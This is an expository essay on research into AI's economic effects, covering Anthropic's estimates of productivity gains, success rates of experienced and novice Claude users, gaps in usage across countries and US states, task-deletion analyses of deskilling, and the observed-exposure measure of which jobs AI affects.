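Each f is a task's share of working time. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks depend on each other, as lesson plans and lessons do, and the slow ones become bottlenecks. When it is above 1, workers can make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones. When it is exactly 1, the formula gives the same result as Hulten's theorem. Anthropic then adds up the occupations as before.

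If Claude speeds up half the work in a job tenfold and the other half not at all, then with σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the whole job speeds up by 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or about 1.8 times. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer, since four hours of an eight-hour day shrink to 24 minutes and the other four stay the same. The table shows how this example and Anthropic's national estimates change with σ.

| σ | Speedup of the example job | National gain, points a year | National gain adjusted for success |
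|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.2–2.6 | – |

With σ at 0.5, adjusting for success makes little difference, because the tasks Claude doesn't help with already limit the gain. If the fast half of the example job sped up only fivefold instead of tenfold, the whole job would still be about 1.7 times as fast. A more reliable model would add little to productivity in such jobs unless it also helped with the remaining tasks.

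The API estimates change more with σ than the Claude.ai estimates do, because API use is concentrated in fewer tasks. The example job has a speedup of 3.2 when σ is 1, but this falls to 1.8 when the tasks depend on each other and rises to 3.9 when workers can easily shift toward the fast ones. If Claude instead sped up every task by 3.2 times, the job's speedup would be 3.2 whatever σ is, because no task would lag behind the others. Bottlenecks therefore reduce the same total saving more when it comes from large speedups on a few tasks.

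Bottlenecks also reduce what educated workers gain from a higher speedup. Suppose Claude makes half of one job nine times as fast and half of another 12 times as fast. With σ at 0.5, the whole jobs become 1.80 and 1.85 times as fast, so the second job's advantage shrinks from a third to about 3%. The share of the job that Claude speeds up matters far more. If Claude helped with three-quarters of the first job at the same ninefold speedup, the whole job would be three times as fast.

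## Which people and places benefit first?

People succeed with Claude more often if they have used it for at least six months or know the subject they are working on. In workplace experiments, though, AI has helped beginners most. Both findings can be true, because a beginner can gain more from AI than an expert and still get worse results. Usage per person is highest in rich countries and in US states with many tech workers. The US states that use Claude least are catching up with the others, but the lowest-usage countries are not.

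### Longtime users

In the February 2026 sample, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longtime users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. Anthropic also gives the difference as 10% of the newer users' success rate. That would be six or seven points if the rate was about two-thirds, as it was for all users in November, so the two figures don't quite match.

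To check whether longtime users succeed more often just because they bring different tasks, Anthropic used a regression to compare them with newer users within the same O*NET task and request cluster. One cluster, for example, covers financial analysis and valuation of particular companies. The choice of task explained roughly two points of the original five-point gap, leaving about three. When Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country, and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, the gap was about four points.

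Practice could explain the rest. Longtime users go back and forth with Claude more and are less likely to hand over a task in one go. This is evidence against Anthropic's 2025 suggestion that experienced users might automate more. Users' prompts also become more demanding, by almost one year of schooling for every year since they signed up. Someone who has learned which details to give Claude, and when to reject an answer, should get better results from the same model.

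But people who signed up early may have been better at using Claude from the start. Many probably had technical jobs, and comparing them with newcomers on the same task doesn't remove that difference. The comparison also leaves out everyone who tried Claude and gave up. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%. The average is 70%. If half of the less successful group quits, the average among those who stay rises to 73%, although nobody has improved. That increase is as large as the difference Anthropic found within tasks.

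Following the same people over time would remove the differences between early and late adopters. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, did this for the company's staff and found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence that the tools help than a comparison between different employees would be. It still doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because the tools were also improving, and it may not apply elsewhere, because few other workplaces have reorganized their work around AI as thoroughly as Anthropic has.

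### Expertise in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines users' knowledge of the task rather than how long they have had an account. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

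Someone can count as an expert in this sense without knowing how to program. For example, an accountant who has never written code can do so by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and noticing the case it gets wrong. A senior engineer who asks a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

Anthropic's strictest measure of a session's outcome is verified success. A session counts only if Claude judges that the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history, or the user's explicit confirmation. The table shows the results, including those for sessions that hit trouble (errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user).

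| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed without writing any code, after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

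Success rates rise mostly between novice and intermediate users, and experts do only slightly better than intermediate users. The comparison uses sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separates people with software jobs from everyone else. This means experts' higher success rate isn't just a result of working on different projects.

A user's occupation makes much less difference. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in 30% of their sessions, and people in other jobs in 26%. In sessions that added or changed code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and on the looser measure of at least partial success they were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers on verified success. Anthropic suggests that management experience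 may help people direct an agent, or that managers may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

Experts also get more work out of each prompt. A typical novice prompt leads Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert prompt. Much of this difference arises because experts bring different work to Claude. After accounting for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more text, or about 41% more actions and 63% more text over the four steps from novice to expert.

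The study's main weakness is that Claude rates both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run tests may look more expert, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. A session that goes badly may also make the user look less competent, since Claude will have more to correct. This overlap could explain part of the gap in verified success. The looser measure of success doesn't require hard evidence, so its gap of 14 or 15 points is harder to dismiss, but it also depends on Claude's reading of the session. No one knows whether people went on to use the code.

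### Experiments in which beginners gained most

The best-known evidence that AI helps beginners comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Access to it raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average.

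The gains varied greatly with skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction before they got the assistant. With it, the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change in speed and slight declines in the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. Gains also varied with experience. Agents in their first month improved the most, and those with more than a year in the job showed no gain.

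New agents started out solving about 1.8 problems per hour. They reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it. The researchers think the assistant passed on the best agents' habits, because weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Strong agents had little to learn from suggestions based on their own methods, and these may have distracted them or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

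The support agents also seem to have learned from the assistant's suggestions. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimate is imprecise. The agents were also getting better at their job, whereas Anthropic proposes that longtime Claude users may be getting better at using Claude.

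The company assigned the assistant at random only in a pilot with about 50 workers. Otherwise, managers chose who got it and when, and they might have favored promising agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by using the date an agent's team first got access, instead of the agent's own date, and found the same effects on speed. The pilot gave similar results.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Some customer-service agents were given an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. On average, agents with access worked faster and got better ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days.

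Agents with the lowest earlier ratings again gained most, but this time the top fifth did clearly worse, with lower ratings and more customers contacting support again. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from a given chat and took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a way of working that already served these agents well.

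Support work is fairly standardized, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite earlier trials in professional writing, programming, law exams and management consulting in which less skilled people made most of the gains. The consulting trial also found that AI could make results worse on tasks beyond its abilities.

### How both findings can hold

The experiments measure how much people improve with AI, while Anthropic's data show only how well people do with it, not how the same people would have done without it. If a beginner solves 20% of problems alone and 60% with AI, and an expert goes from 80% to 90%, the beginner gains four times as much. But anyone who saw only the results with AI would conclude that it works better for the expert.

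The tools also supply different kinds of knowledge. At the software company, the customer described the problem and the assistant suggested a reply unprompted, which provided much of what a new agent lacked. By contrast, a Claude Code user has to decide what the program should do. In a typical session, the user makes about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude can write the nurse's script, but the nurse has to explain the ward's overtime rules.

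Claude Code appears to help beginners in one important way, since people without software jobs succeed at coding with it almost as often as people who have them. Claude seems to supply the programming skill they lack, much as the support assistant supplied the habits of good agents. Knowledge of the task itself still matters, though a moderate amount brings most of the benefit. To measure the gains directly, researchers would have to test people's expertise and then give a random half of them access to Claude Code.

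Who benefits first also depends on who uses AI. In both support studies, the company provided the assistant to its workers, whereas most people on Claude.ai signed up on their own. The earliest of these users were disproportionately technical. A professional who uses Claude every day can therefore gain more in total than a beginner who would gain more per task but rarely uses it.

### What users say they gain, and the gender gap

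In Anthropic's June 2026 survey, 86% of respondents reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. Majorities also said that they learned more with AI (68%) and that it had made their skills more valuable (57%). A smaller share (27%) said Claude saved them money on services they would otherwise buy.

These figures are weak evidence about people who tried Claude and found it useless, because the survey left out infrequent users. People are also poor judges of their own learning. Respondents who handed more of their work to Claude were as likely as others to say they were learning, but Anthropic notes that skills can erode even while people feel they are learning more.

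Other survey data suggest that very large time savings are less common outside the AI industry. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people about tasks that AI is well suited for. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Roughly three-quarters of these US workers therefore did not report even a fourfold speedup, while Claude estimates a ninefold speedup for high school-level prompts.

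Anthropic's staff have more practice with AI and probably do more of the work it handles well, so they may actually save more time. They also have reasons to think highly of their own product, which may lead them to overestimate the savings. The gap of 33 percentage points could reflect both. Sacher and colleagues rely on people's own estimates rather than timed work.

Women made up only 12% of survey respondents. Their share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations, and their share of automated sessions was 7.3 points lower. They were also marginally less likely to use Claude for work, but they spent more active time in chat and refined their results more often.

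It isn't clear that women benefit less as a result. Longtime users also refine their results more, and they succeed more often than newcomers. But Claude Code gives Claude more freedom to act than chat does, and if the largest time savings come from handing over long jobs, men would get more of those savings. The 12% figure is a much larger concern. If it is even roughly right for regular users, most of the early gains from Claude go to men, however well Claude works for the women who use it.

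### Where people use Claude most

To compare places of different sizes, Anthropic divides a place's share of Claude usage by its share of the working-age population:

usage index = share of Claude usage ÷ share of working-age population

A place with 1% of the world's working-age people and 2.1% of Claude usage has an index of 2.1, which was Anthropic's figure for Denmark in November 2025. An index below 1 means people there use Claude less than average. India had 5.8% of Claude.ai usage that month, second only to the US, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. But its share of the world's working-age population is much larger, so its index is below 1.

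Within the US, the mix of jobs predicts usage best. A state with a 1% higher share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs (4.04% instead of 4%, for example) has 0.36% more usage per head. This relationship predicts 28% more usage per head in a state with twice another state's share of these workers. The share of these workers accounts for nearly two-thirds of the differences in usage per head between states.

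But programming can't be the whole reason. Washington, DC had the highest index in the US in August 2025, at 3.82, and Anthropic found that the most distinctive uses there were editing documents and searching for information. The share of tech workers may partly be a proxy for the share of office and professional workers in general.

Anthropic compared each state's whole workforce with the mix of tasks on Claude using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. States with a lower divergence used Claude more. Having many arts and media workers brings a state closer to Claude's mix, while having many drivers and warehouse workers moves it further away.

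Income is the strongest predictor of Claude usage per head across countries. A country with 1% higher GDP per head has about 0.7% more usage per head. At that rate, a country twice as rich would have 62% more usage per head, and one ten times as rich would have five times as much. The link was steeper among US states in August 2025, when a state with 1% higher income had 1.8% more usage, but individual states strayed further from the pattern than countries did.

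Richer countries tend to have better internet access and more desk jobs, and their residents can more easily pay for a subscription. Any of these could affect Claude usage more than income itself. The index covers only Claude, so a country with low Claude usage may use another AI service heavily.

Coursework is a more common use of Claude in poorer countries, while work and personal use are more common in richer ones. Where few people use Claude, those who do are often technical users with demanding projects, so use in some poorer countries is more complex than in richer ones. Users in poorer countries also hand over whole tasks more often, even after Anthropic accounts for the mix of tasks.

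### Do more sophisticated prompts get better answers?

In the January report, Anthropic found that places where prompts take more schooling to understand also get responses that take more schooling to understand. The correlation was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 49 US states and Washington, DC. The US figure leaves out Wyoming, where much of the traffic was abusive. Anthropic takes this to suggest that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be", and that countries with more educated populations may gain more from AI.

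The correlation shows that, on average, the level of Claude's answers closely matches the level of the questions, but not that more sophisticated answers are more useful. A parent who asks in plain words why a child's ear hurts is probably better served by a plain answer than by one written for doctors. The subject also affects both scores, since a physics question and its answer both need technical terms. Because the scores are averages for whole countries and states, they can't show what would happen if one person wrote a more sophisticated prompt.

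Anthropic's success figures give little support to the stronger claim. Across countries, success is lower where prompts take more schooling, which Anthropic suggests is because educated populations attempt harder tasks. The relationship is reversed across US states, but it is no longer statistically significant after accounting for income, use case and the other measures. A fair test would give Claude the same request in simple and in sophisticated language and have people compare the answers without knowing which was which.

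### How fast are the gaps closing?

Between August and November 2025, Claude usage became more even across US states. The Gini coefficient, which would be zero if every state had the same usage per head, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. To estimate how long the rest would take, Anthropic assumed that every state's usage index moves toward 1 by the following rule:

index this quarter = (index last quarter)^β

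If β is 1, nothing changes, and the further it is below 1, the faster the index approaches 1. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a multiplication:

ln(index this quarter) = β × ln(index last quarter)

The gap, measured as the logarithm of the index, therefore shrinks by the same factor, β, every quarter, so β^n of it remains after n quarters. The gap is 90% closed when β^n = 0.1, or n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(β). With β at 0.77, this takes 8.8 quarters, or 2.2 years. The table applies the rule to a state that starts with twice the average usage.

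| β | Index after one year | Index after five years | Time to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 2.2 years |
| 0.89 | 1.54 | 1.07 | 4.9 years |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 57 years |

Anthropic's simplest estimate was 0.77, but chance can make that figure too low. If a small state happened to have an unusually busy week in August, its index would probably fall by November even if its residents' habits had not changed. The index of a state with an unusually quiet week would probably rise, and both changes would look like convergence.

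To reduce this problem, Anthropic predicted each state's August index from its mix of jobs and used only that prediction, which a busy week doesn't affect. This raised β to 0.89 and the time to about five years. Anthropic's range of two to five years comes from the two estimates. The last row of the table shows a pace similar to that of important twentieth-century technologies, which took about half a century to spread across the US.

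The evidence for such fast convergence was weak. It came from a single three-month change, and the estimate of 0.89 differed from 1 only at the 10% significance level. A version that gave more weight to larger states did not clearly differ from 1. The rule also assumes that every state will end up with the same usage per head. If tech workers keep using Claude more than other people do, usage per head will stay higher in states with many of them, and the gaps between states will not close completely.

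With data up to February 2026, Anthropic revised the estimate to five to nine years. If the estimate again refers to closing 90% of the gap, β is about 0.89 to 0.94. States were still becoming more alike, but more slowly. The top five states' share of population-adjusted usage fell from 30% in August to 24% in February. It would be about 10% if usage per person were equal everywhere.

Usage became slightly more unequal between countries over the same six months. The gaps barely changed from August to November, but by February the 20 countries with the highest usage per head had 48% of population-adjusted usage, up from 45%. In September 2025, Anthropic warned that the benefits of AI might concentrate in already rich regions and reverse some of the progress poorer ones had made in catching up economically in recent decades. A three-point rise in half a year is too small to establish such a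 trend, but it gives no sign that poorer countries are closing the gap in usage.

Lower usage in poorer countries doesn't necessarily mean that each user there benefits less. In the June survey, respondents' estimates of how much of their work AI could already do were about ten percentage points lower in high-income countries than elsewhere. AI may therefore save users in poorer countries more of their working time, but it may also be able to replace more of their work.

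## Does Claude take over the skilled or the routine part of a job?

In most jobs, people use Claude more for the tasks that take more schooling. When Anthropic removed every task it had seen on Claude from each occupation's task list, the remaining tasks usually required less education than the full list. Anthropic calls this deskilling. But the calculation assumes that workers stop doing the removed tasks, and usage data alone can't show whether they do. Even if they did stop, the effect on pay and employment would depend on who can do the remaining work and how much of it customers want.

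### How many jobs have tasks on Claude

Task coverage is the share of an occupation's O*NET tasks that have appeared in Claude usage. In the first edition's data, from January 2025, 36% of occupations had coverage of at least a quarter, and about 4% had coverage of at least three-quarters. In the January 2026 report, the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks covered rose to 49%. These figures count every occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it.

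The rise from 36% to 49% overstates how much Claude usage spread. Anthropic got the higher figure by pooling data across its reports, so the figure can't fall: a task that has appeared once stays covered even if people stop using Claude for it. Each new sample also gives rare tasks another chance to clear the privacy minimum, which would raise coverage even if nobody changed how they used Claude. Anthropic (2026) still put the figure at about 49% after adding the February 2026 sample, because almost all the tasks in that sample had appeared before.

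Very little usage is also enough to cover a quarter of a job. For an occupation with 20 listed tasks, five must appear in at least 15 conversations each. That could be as few as 75 conversations in a sample of a million.

### How much of the working day Claude could do

Task coverage gives the same weight to a task that fills most of the day and one that comes up twice a year. It also ignores whether Claude does the task well. The January report therefore introduced effective AI coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully:

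effective AI coverage = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each w is a task's share of working time, and each p is Claude's success rate on it, or zero if the task hasn't appeared. Anthropic calculated the time shares by combining Claude's estimates of how long each task takes with workers' reports, from O*NET surveys, of how often they do it.

Suppose a clerk works 40 hours a week on three tasks, two of which have appeared on Claude.

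| Task | Hours each time | Times a week | Share of time | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering records | 5 | 5 | 62.5% | 70% | 43.8% |
| Answering phone calls | 2 | 5 | 25% | Not seen | 0% |
| Writing a weekly report | 5 | 1 | 12.5% | 60% | 7.5% |

Task coverage is 67%, and effective coverage is about 51%. If phone calls had appeared on Claude instead of record entry, with the same 70% success rate, task coverage would still be 67%, but effective coverage would be 25%.

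This is why data entry keyers rank near the top. Only two of their nine tasks have appeared on Claude, but one of them, reading and entering data from source documents, takes up more of their time than any other task, and Claude has a high success rate on it. Half of microbiologists' tasks have appeared, but the most time-consuming ones, hands-on research with specialized laboratory equipment, have not, so their effective coverage is lower than their task coverage would suggest.

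Occupations with nearly all their tasks covered tend to have lower effective coverage than task coverage. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if Claude succeeds two-thirds of the time, even an occupation with every task covered can't have effective coverage above 67%.

Radiologists rank higher on effective coverage than on task coverage, because Claude has high success rates on their two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports on them. But Anthropic had earlier estimated that Claude cuts the time spent checking such images by only 20%. Successes count fully toward effective coverage however little time they save, so a high score doesn't mean that Claude is about to take over most of a radiologist's work. Some of the conversations matched to these tasks may also come from patients asking what a scan shows.

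### What remains after the covered tasks are gone

To distinguish the skilled parts of a job from the rest, which effective coverage doesn't do, Anthropic used its predictions of the schooling each task requires. It averaged these predictions across all of an occupation's tasks, then again without the tasks seen on Claude.

Answering this question requires comparing tasks within each occupation, because national averages can't separate the skilled part of a job from the routine part. Tasks on Claude average 14.4 years of schooling, compared with 13.2 for all tasks, so removing them must lower the national average. The average would fall even if Claude took a random half of lawyers' tasks and none of cooks', which would leave the lawyers' remaining work as demanding as before.

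In most occupations, the average fell. The table gives Anthropic's examples, with the predicted years of schooling where it published them.

| Occupation | Seen on Claude, so deleted | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Analyzing developments in a field to see what needs revising (18.7); reviewing published material and recommending changes (16.4) | Drawing sketches to illustrate material (13.6); observing production and experiments (13.5) |
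| Travel agents | Planning and selling tour packages (13.5); computing travel costs (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0); collecting payment (11.5) |
| Real estate managers | Maintaining sales records (12.8); checking rents against the market (12.6) | Securing loans; negotiating with architecture firms; meeting with boards |

If the four tasks listed for technical writers were the whole job, the average schooling it requires would fall from 15.6 years to 13.6. For travel agents, the same calculation gives a drop from 12.6 years to 11.8. The average also falls for several teaching jobs, because people use Claude for grading, advising students, writing grant applications and doing research, while teachers still have to give lessons in person and manage a classroom.

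Real estate managers are an exception. Claude usage covers their routine paperwork, and the remaining tasks require professional judgment and face-to-face negotiation, so the average rises.

### Why losing skilled tasks can raise employment

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that a job can gain workers when a machine takes over its hardest tasks. In their model, a worker can do any task up to a certain level of expertise and none above it. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in it must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't, so workers can enter only if they have enough expertise for the hardest remaining task.

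When a machine takes over the hardest task in a job, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and wages fall. When it takes over easier tasks, the job still requires the same expertise, and the experts get more done. Their wages rise, but employment falls relative to occupations that have become easier to enter.

Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who once needed to know a city's streets. Satellite navigation replaced that knowledge, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

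The main example in *Expertise* is a pair of clerical jobs that lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices but kept counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

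To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared the task lists of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by the words in each task description, treating a word as expert if it is rare and mostly confined to one field, like "conduit". An occupation whose expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of the spread between occupations) in a decade tended to have about 1.8% more wage growth and 5.1% less employment growth than others. The pattern is fairly reliable, but changes in expertise accounted for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that the other factors in the analysis did not explain.

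The number of tasks also matters, and it can reverse the prediction for employment. When the analysis excluded four occupations whose employment had collapsed, losing a tenth of an occupation's tasks in a decade was associated with about 14% lower employment if average expertise stayed the same. If losing those tasks also lowered average expertise by a tenth of a standard deviation, the drop in expertise would raise employment by about 7%, leaving it about 7% lower overall. Fewer tasks and less expertise were both associated with lower wages, though the estimate for the number of tasks was imprecise.

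Anthropic applied only the expertise part of this framework to its own results. It wrote that technical writers and travel agents might see lower wages and more employment, and real estate managers higher wages and less employment, if schooling can stand in for expertise. But by Autor and Thompson's estimates, when a job loses a tenth of its tasks, the expertise it requires would have to fall by about a fifth of a standard deviation for employment to hold steady. Anthropic also cited a 2020 study by Webb, which found that both employment and wages fell in occupations exposed to earlier technologies that automated their tasks.

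Machines took over nearly all the work in the four occupations left out of the analysis: telephone operators, office machine operators, and two groups of factory machine operators. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that every occupation keeps some work that only people can do, and that demand grows strongly enough when the work gets cheaper. If either assumption fails, making an occupation easier to enter won't protect its jobs.

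### How far a deletion exercise can predict

Autor and Thompson ran an exercise much like Anthropic's on the computer era, and they could check it against what happened. They deleted every routine task from each occupation's 1977 task list and calculated how the average expertise would change. Expertise tended to change in the direction they predicted, and occupations' relative wages rose or fell with it. This is good evidence that such calculations can predict the direction of change. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they argue that which tasks AI automates will matter, not only how many.

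However, the actual changes in expertise were much smaller than the full deletion implied. Routine tasks fell from 50% of all listed tasks in 1977 to 32% in 2018, so many remained after four decades of computerization. Occupations also gained tasks, and 77% of the new ones involved abstract work such as analysis and problem-solving. Anthropic's exercise deletes every covered task at once and adds none, so it probably overstates the size of the change even where it gets the direction right.

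Using averages causes another problem. In Autor and Thompson's model, the hardest remaining task decides who can enter a job, but their data analysis uses average expertise, as does Anthropic's. Suppose a job has three tasks that need 12, 16 and 18 years of schooling. If Claude takes over the middle one, the average falls from 15.3 to 15, and Anthropic's method counts the job as deskilled, even though it still requires 18 years of schooling. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, likewise finds in a theoretical model that wage changes follow changes in a job's most expert task, provided the going price of each level of expertise stays the same.

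### Use is not replacement

Anthropic's exercise treats a task as gone once it appears in Claude usage. That may be roughly right for data entry, since a clerk doesn't have to enter a record that Claude has entered. The assumption is less convincing for a teacher's lecture. A conversation matched to lecturing may come from a teacher preparing notes or a student who missed the class, and either way the teacher still gives the lecture. More than half of Claude.ai conversations are augmentation, in which the user stays involved in the work. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's later measure, observed exposure, counts only work-related use and gives automated use more weight.

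Some of the tasks left for people may also be disappearing for other reasons. Printing tickets and collecting payment remain on the travel agents' list because people rarely bring them to Claude, but booking websites already do both. The predicted rise in travel agents' employment depends on such tasks, but an agency that handed its planning to Claude would be unlikely to hire more people to print tickets.

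People also have to do the work that Claude fails at. If Claude succeeds on two-thirds of the attempts at each covered task and people do the rest, the average schooling in the four-task example for technical writers would fall by one year instead of two.

Someone also has to notice when Claude has failed. If a technical writer must check Claude's analysis of developments in a field, the job still requires the expertise for that analysis and is no easier to enter. Anthropic similarly notes that Claude struggles most on the most complex tasks, which could make skilled professionals more valuable as judges of its work. However, the success rate on Claude.ai was only four percentage points lower for college-level tasks than for the simplest ones, so the argument depends more on how hard the work is to check than on how much more often Claude fails at it.

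Cheaper work can also increase demand. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when that would be true. A lawyer who spends a tenth as long on each case can take ten times as many cases, so the profession keeps its size only if clients bring ten times as many. If they bring three times as many, 30% of the lawyers could handle them. Better service and lower prices may bring in more cases, but demand would have to grow enormously to offset that much automation.

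### Schooling is not expertise

Anthropic acknowledges that its measure differs from Autor and Thompson's, which would count the electrician's wiring task as expert work. Their measure puts electricians at the 75th percentile of expertise among US workers and proofreaders at the 25th. Electricians also earned about 36% more per hour than proofreaders, based on an average of the 1980 and 2018 figures.

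This difference affects the deskilling result because Claude works mainly with text. Reading and writing tasks tend to resemble those of highly educated workers, so the education model is likely to score them high, while hands-on tasks resemble those in jobs that need less schooling. Deleting the text tasks therefore tends to lower the average score, even when the remaining hands-on work takes years to learn.

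In Autor and Thompson's data, schooling and expertise are only loosely related. In 1980, workers who hadn't finished high school held jobs averaging 0.22 standard deviations below the mean in expertise, while those with postgraduate degrees held jobs averaging 0.28 above it. That difference of half a standard deviation is much smaller than the 1.3 between proofreaders and electricians.

Their measure has weaknesses too. It gives executives low scores because descriptions of their tasks use vague, common phrases such as "prepare plans". Among managers, occupations with higher expertise scores paid slightly less. Repeating Anthropic's exercise with these scores would show whether the deskilling result depends on using schooling to measure skill, but it wouldn't settle the question for management jobs.

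### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

Both exercises remove tasks from a job as if the rest of the job stayed the same. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that automating some tasks can make the others more valuable. The name comes from economist Michael Kremer's model, in which one weak part reduces the value of everything else, as when a faulty O-ring seal caused the space shuttle Challenger disaster.

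In their model, the quality of a job's output is the qualities of its tasks multiplied together, and a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among them. Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of three tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. The output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend three hours on each of the other two, and the output rises to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. Even a machine that does the task half as well would raise the output from 8 to 9.

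Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. When a machine takes over part of a job, workers' income can rise because the remaining tasks are bottlenecks that now matter more. Bottlenecks limited the economy's gains from Claude in the productivity estimates, but here they protect the pay of the people who do those tasks, at least until machines can do the whole job.

This argument applies to effective AI coverage, which adds up tasks as if each contributed separately. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, such sums overstate how much work people lose. The clerk's 51% therefore doesn't imply that an office will need half as many clerks.

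The focus mechanism only helps workers if spending more time on their remaining work improves it. A real estate manager with fewer records to keep can prepare better for a loan negotiation. Both this mechanism and Autor and Thompson's theory therefore suggest higher pay for these managers. A travel agent gains little from spending more time collecting payments, and many people could do that work, so neither theory gives much reason to expect the agent's pay to rise. The effect on technical writers' pay is less clear. Observing an experiment carefully may make a manual much better, but employers may also find it easy to hire someone else to do it.

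Employers can also regroup tasks into different jobs. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could have the radiologist both consult and oversee the AI, or it could leave the consultations to a senior doctor and hire a specialist for the oversight. The two choices would reward different skills, even though AI took over the same task in both. Gans also finds that a firm may keep its most expert job intact and eliminate the less expert job that included the automated task. If Claude takes over legal searches, for example, a law firm might keep its lawyers and cut the assistants who did the searches.

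## What has happened to jobs and hiring in the most exposed occupations?

By mid-2026, unemployment had not risen noticeably more among US workers in the occupations where people use Claude most than among other workers. But employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations. Evidence from inside companies fits this pattern, with few layoffs and many positions that companies decided not to open or refill. It is still unclear how much of the hiring slowdown AI caused.

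### Observed exposure

On 5 March 2026, Anthropic published a measure of which occupations AI is most likely to affect. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described the project as an early-warning system for a collapse in white-collar jobs. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, the Anthropic economists who developed the measure, call it observed exposure. It starts from theoretical exposure, which covers the tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast, and counts only those that people already use Claude for at work:

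observed exposure = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each w is a task's share of working time. Each u is 1 if the use is fully automated, 0.5 if it is augmentation, and 0 if the task is too rare in work-related Claude usage or if a language model couldn't feasibly speed it up.

The clerk in our example spends 62.5% of the week entering records, 25% answering phone calls and 12.5% writing a report. If the employer's software sends the records to Claude automatically and the clerk writes the report with Claude, observed exposure is 62.5% plus half of 12.5%, or about 69%. The clerk's effective AI coverage was lower, at 51%, because that measure also accounts for Claude's failures.

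Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry keyers are at 67%. The Computer and Mathematical group, which includes programmers, averages 33%, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94%. Thirty percent of US workers have an observed exposure of zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

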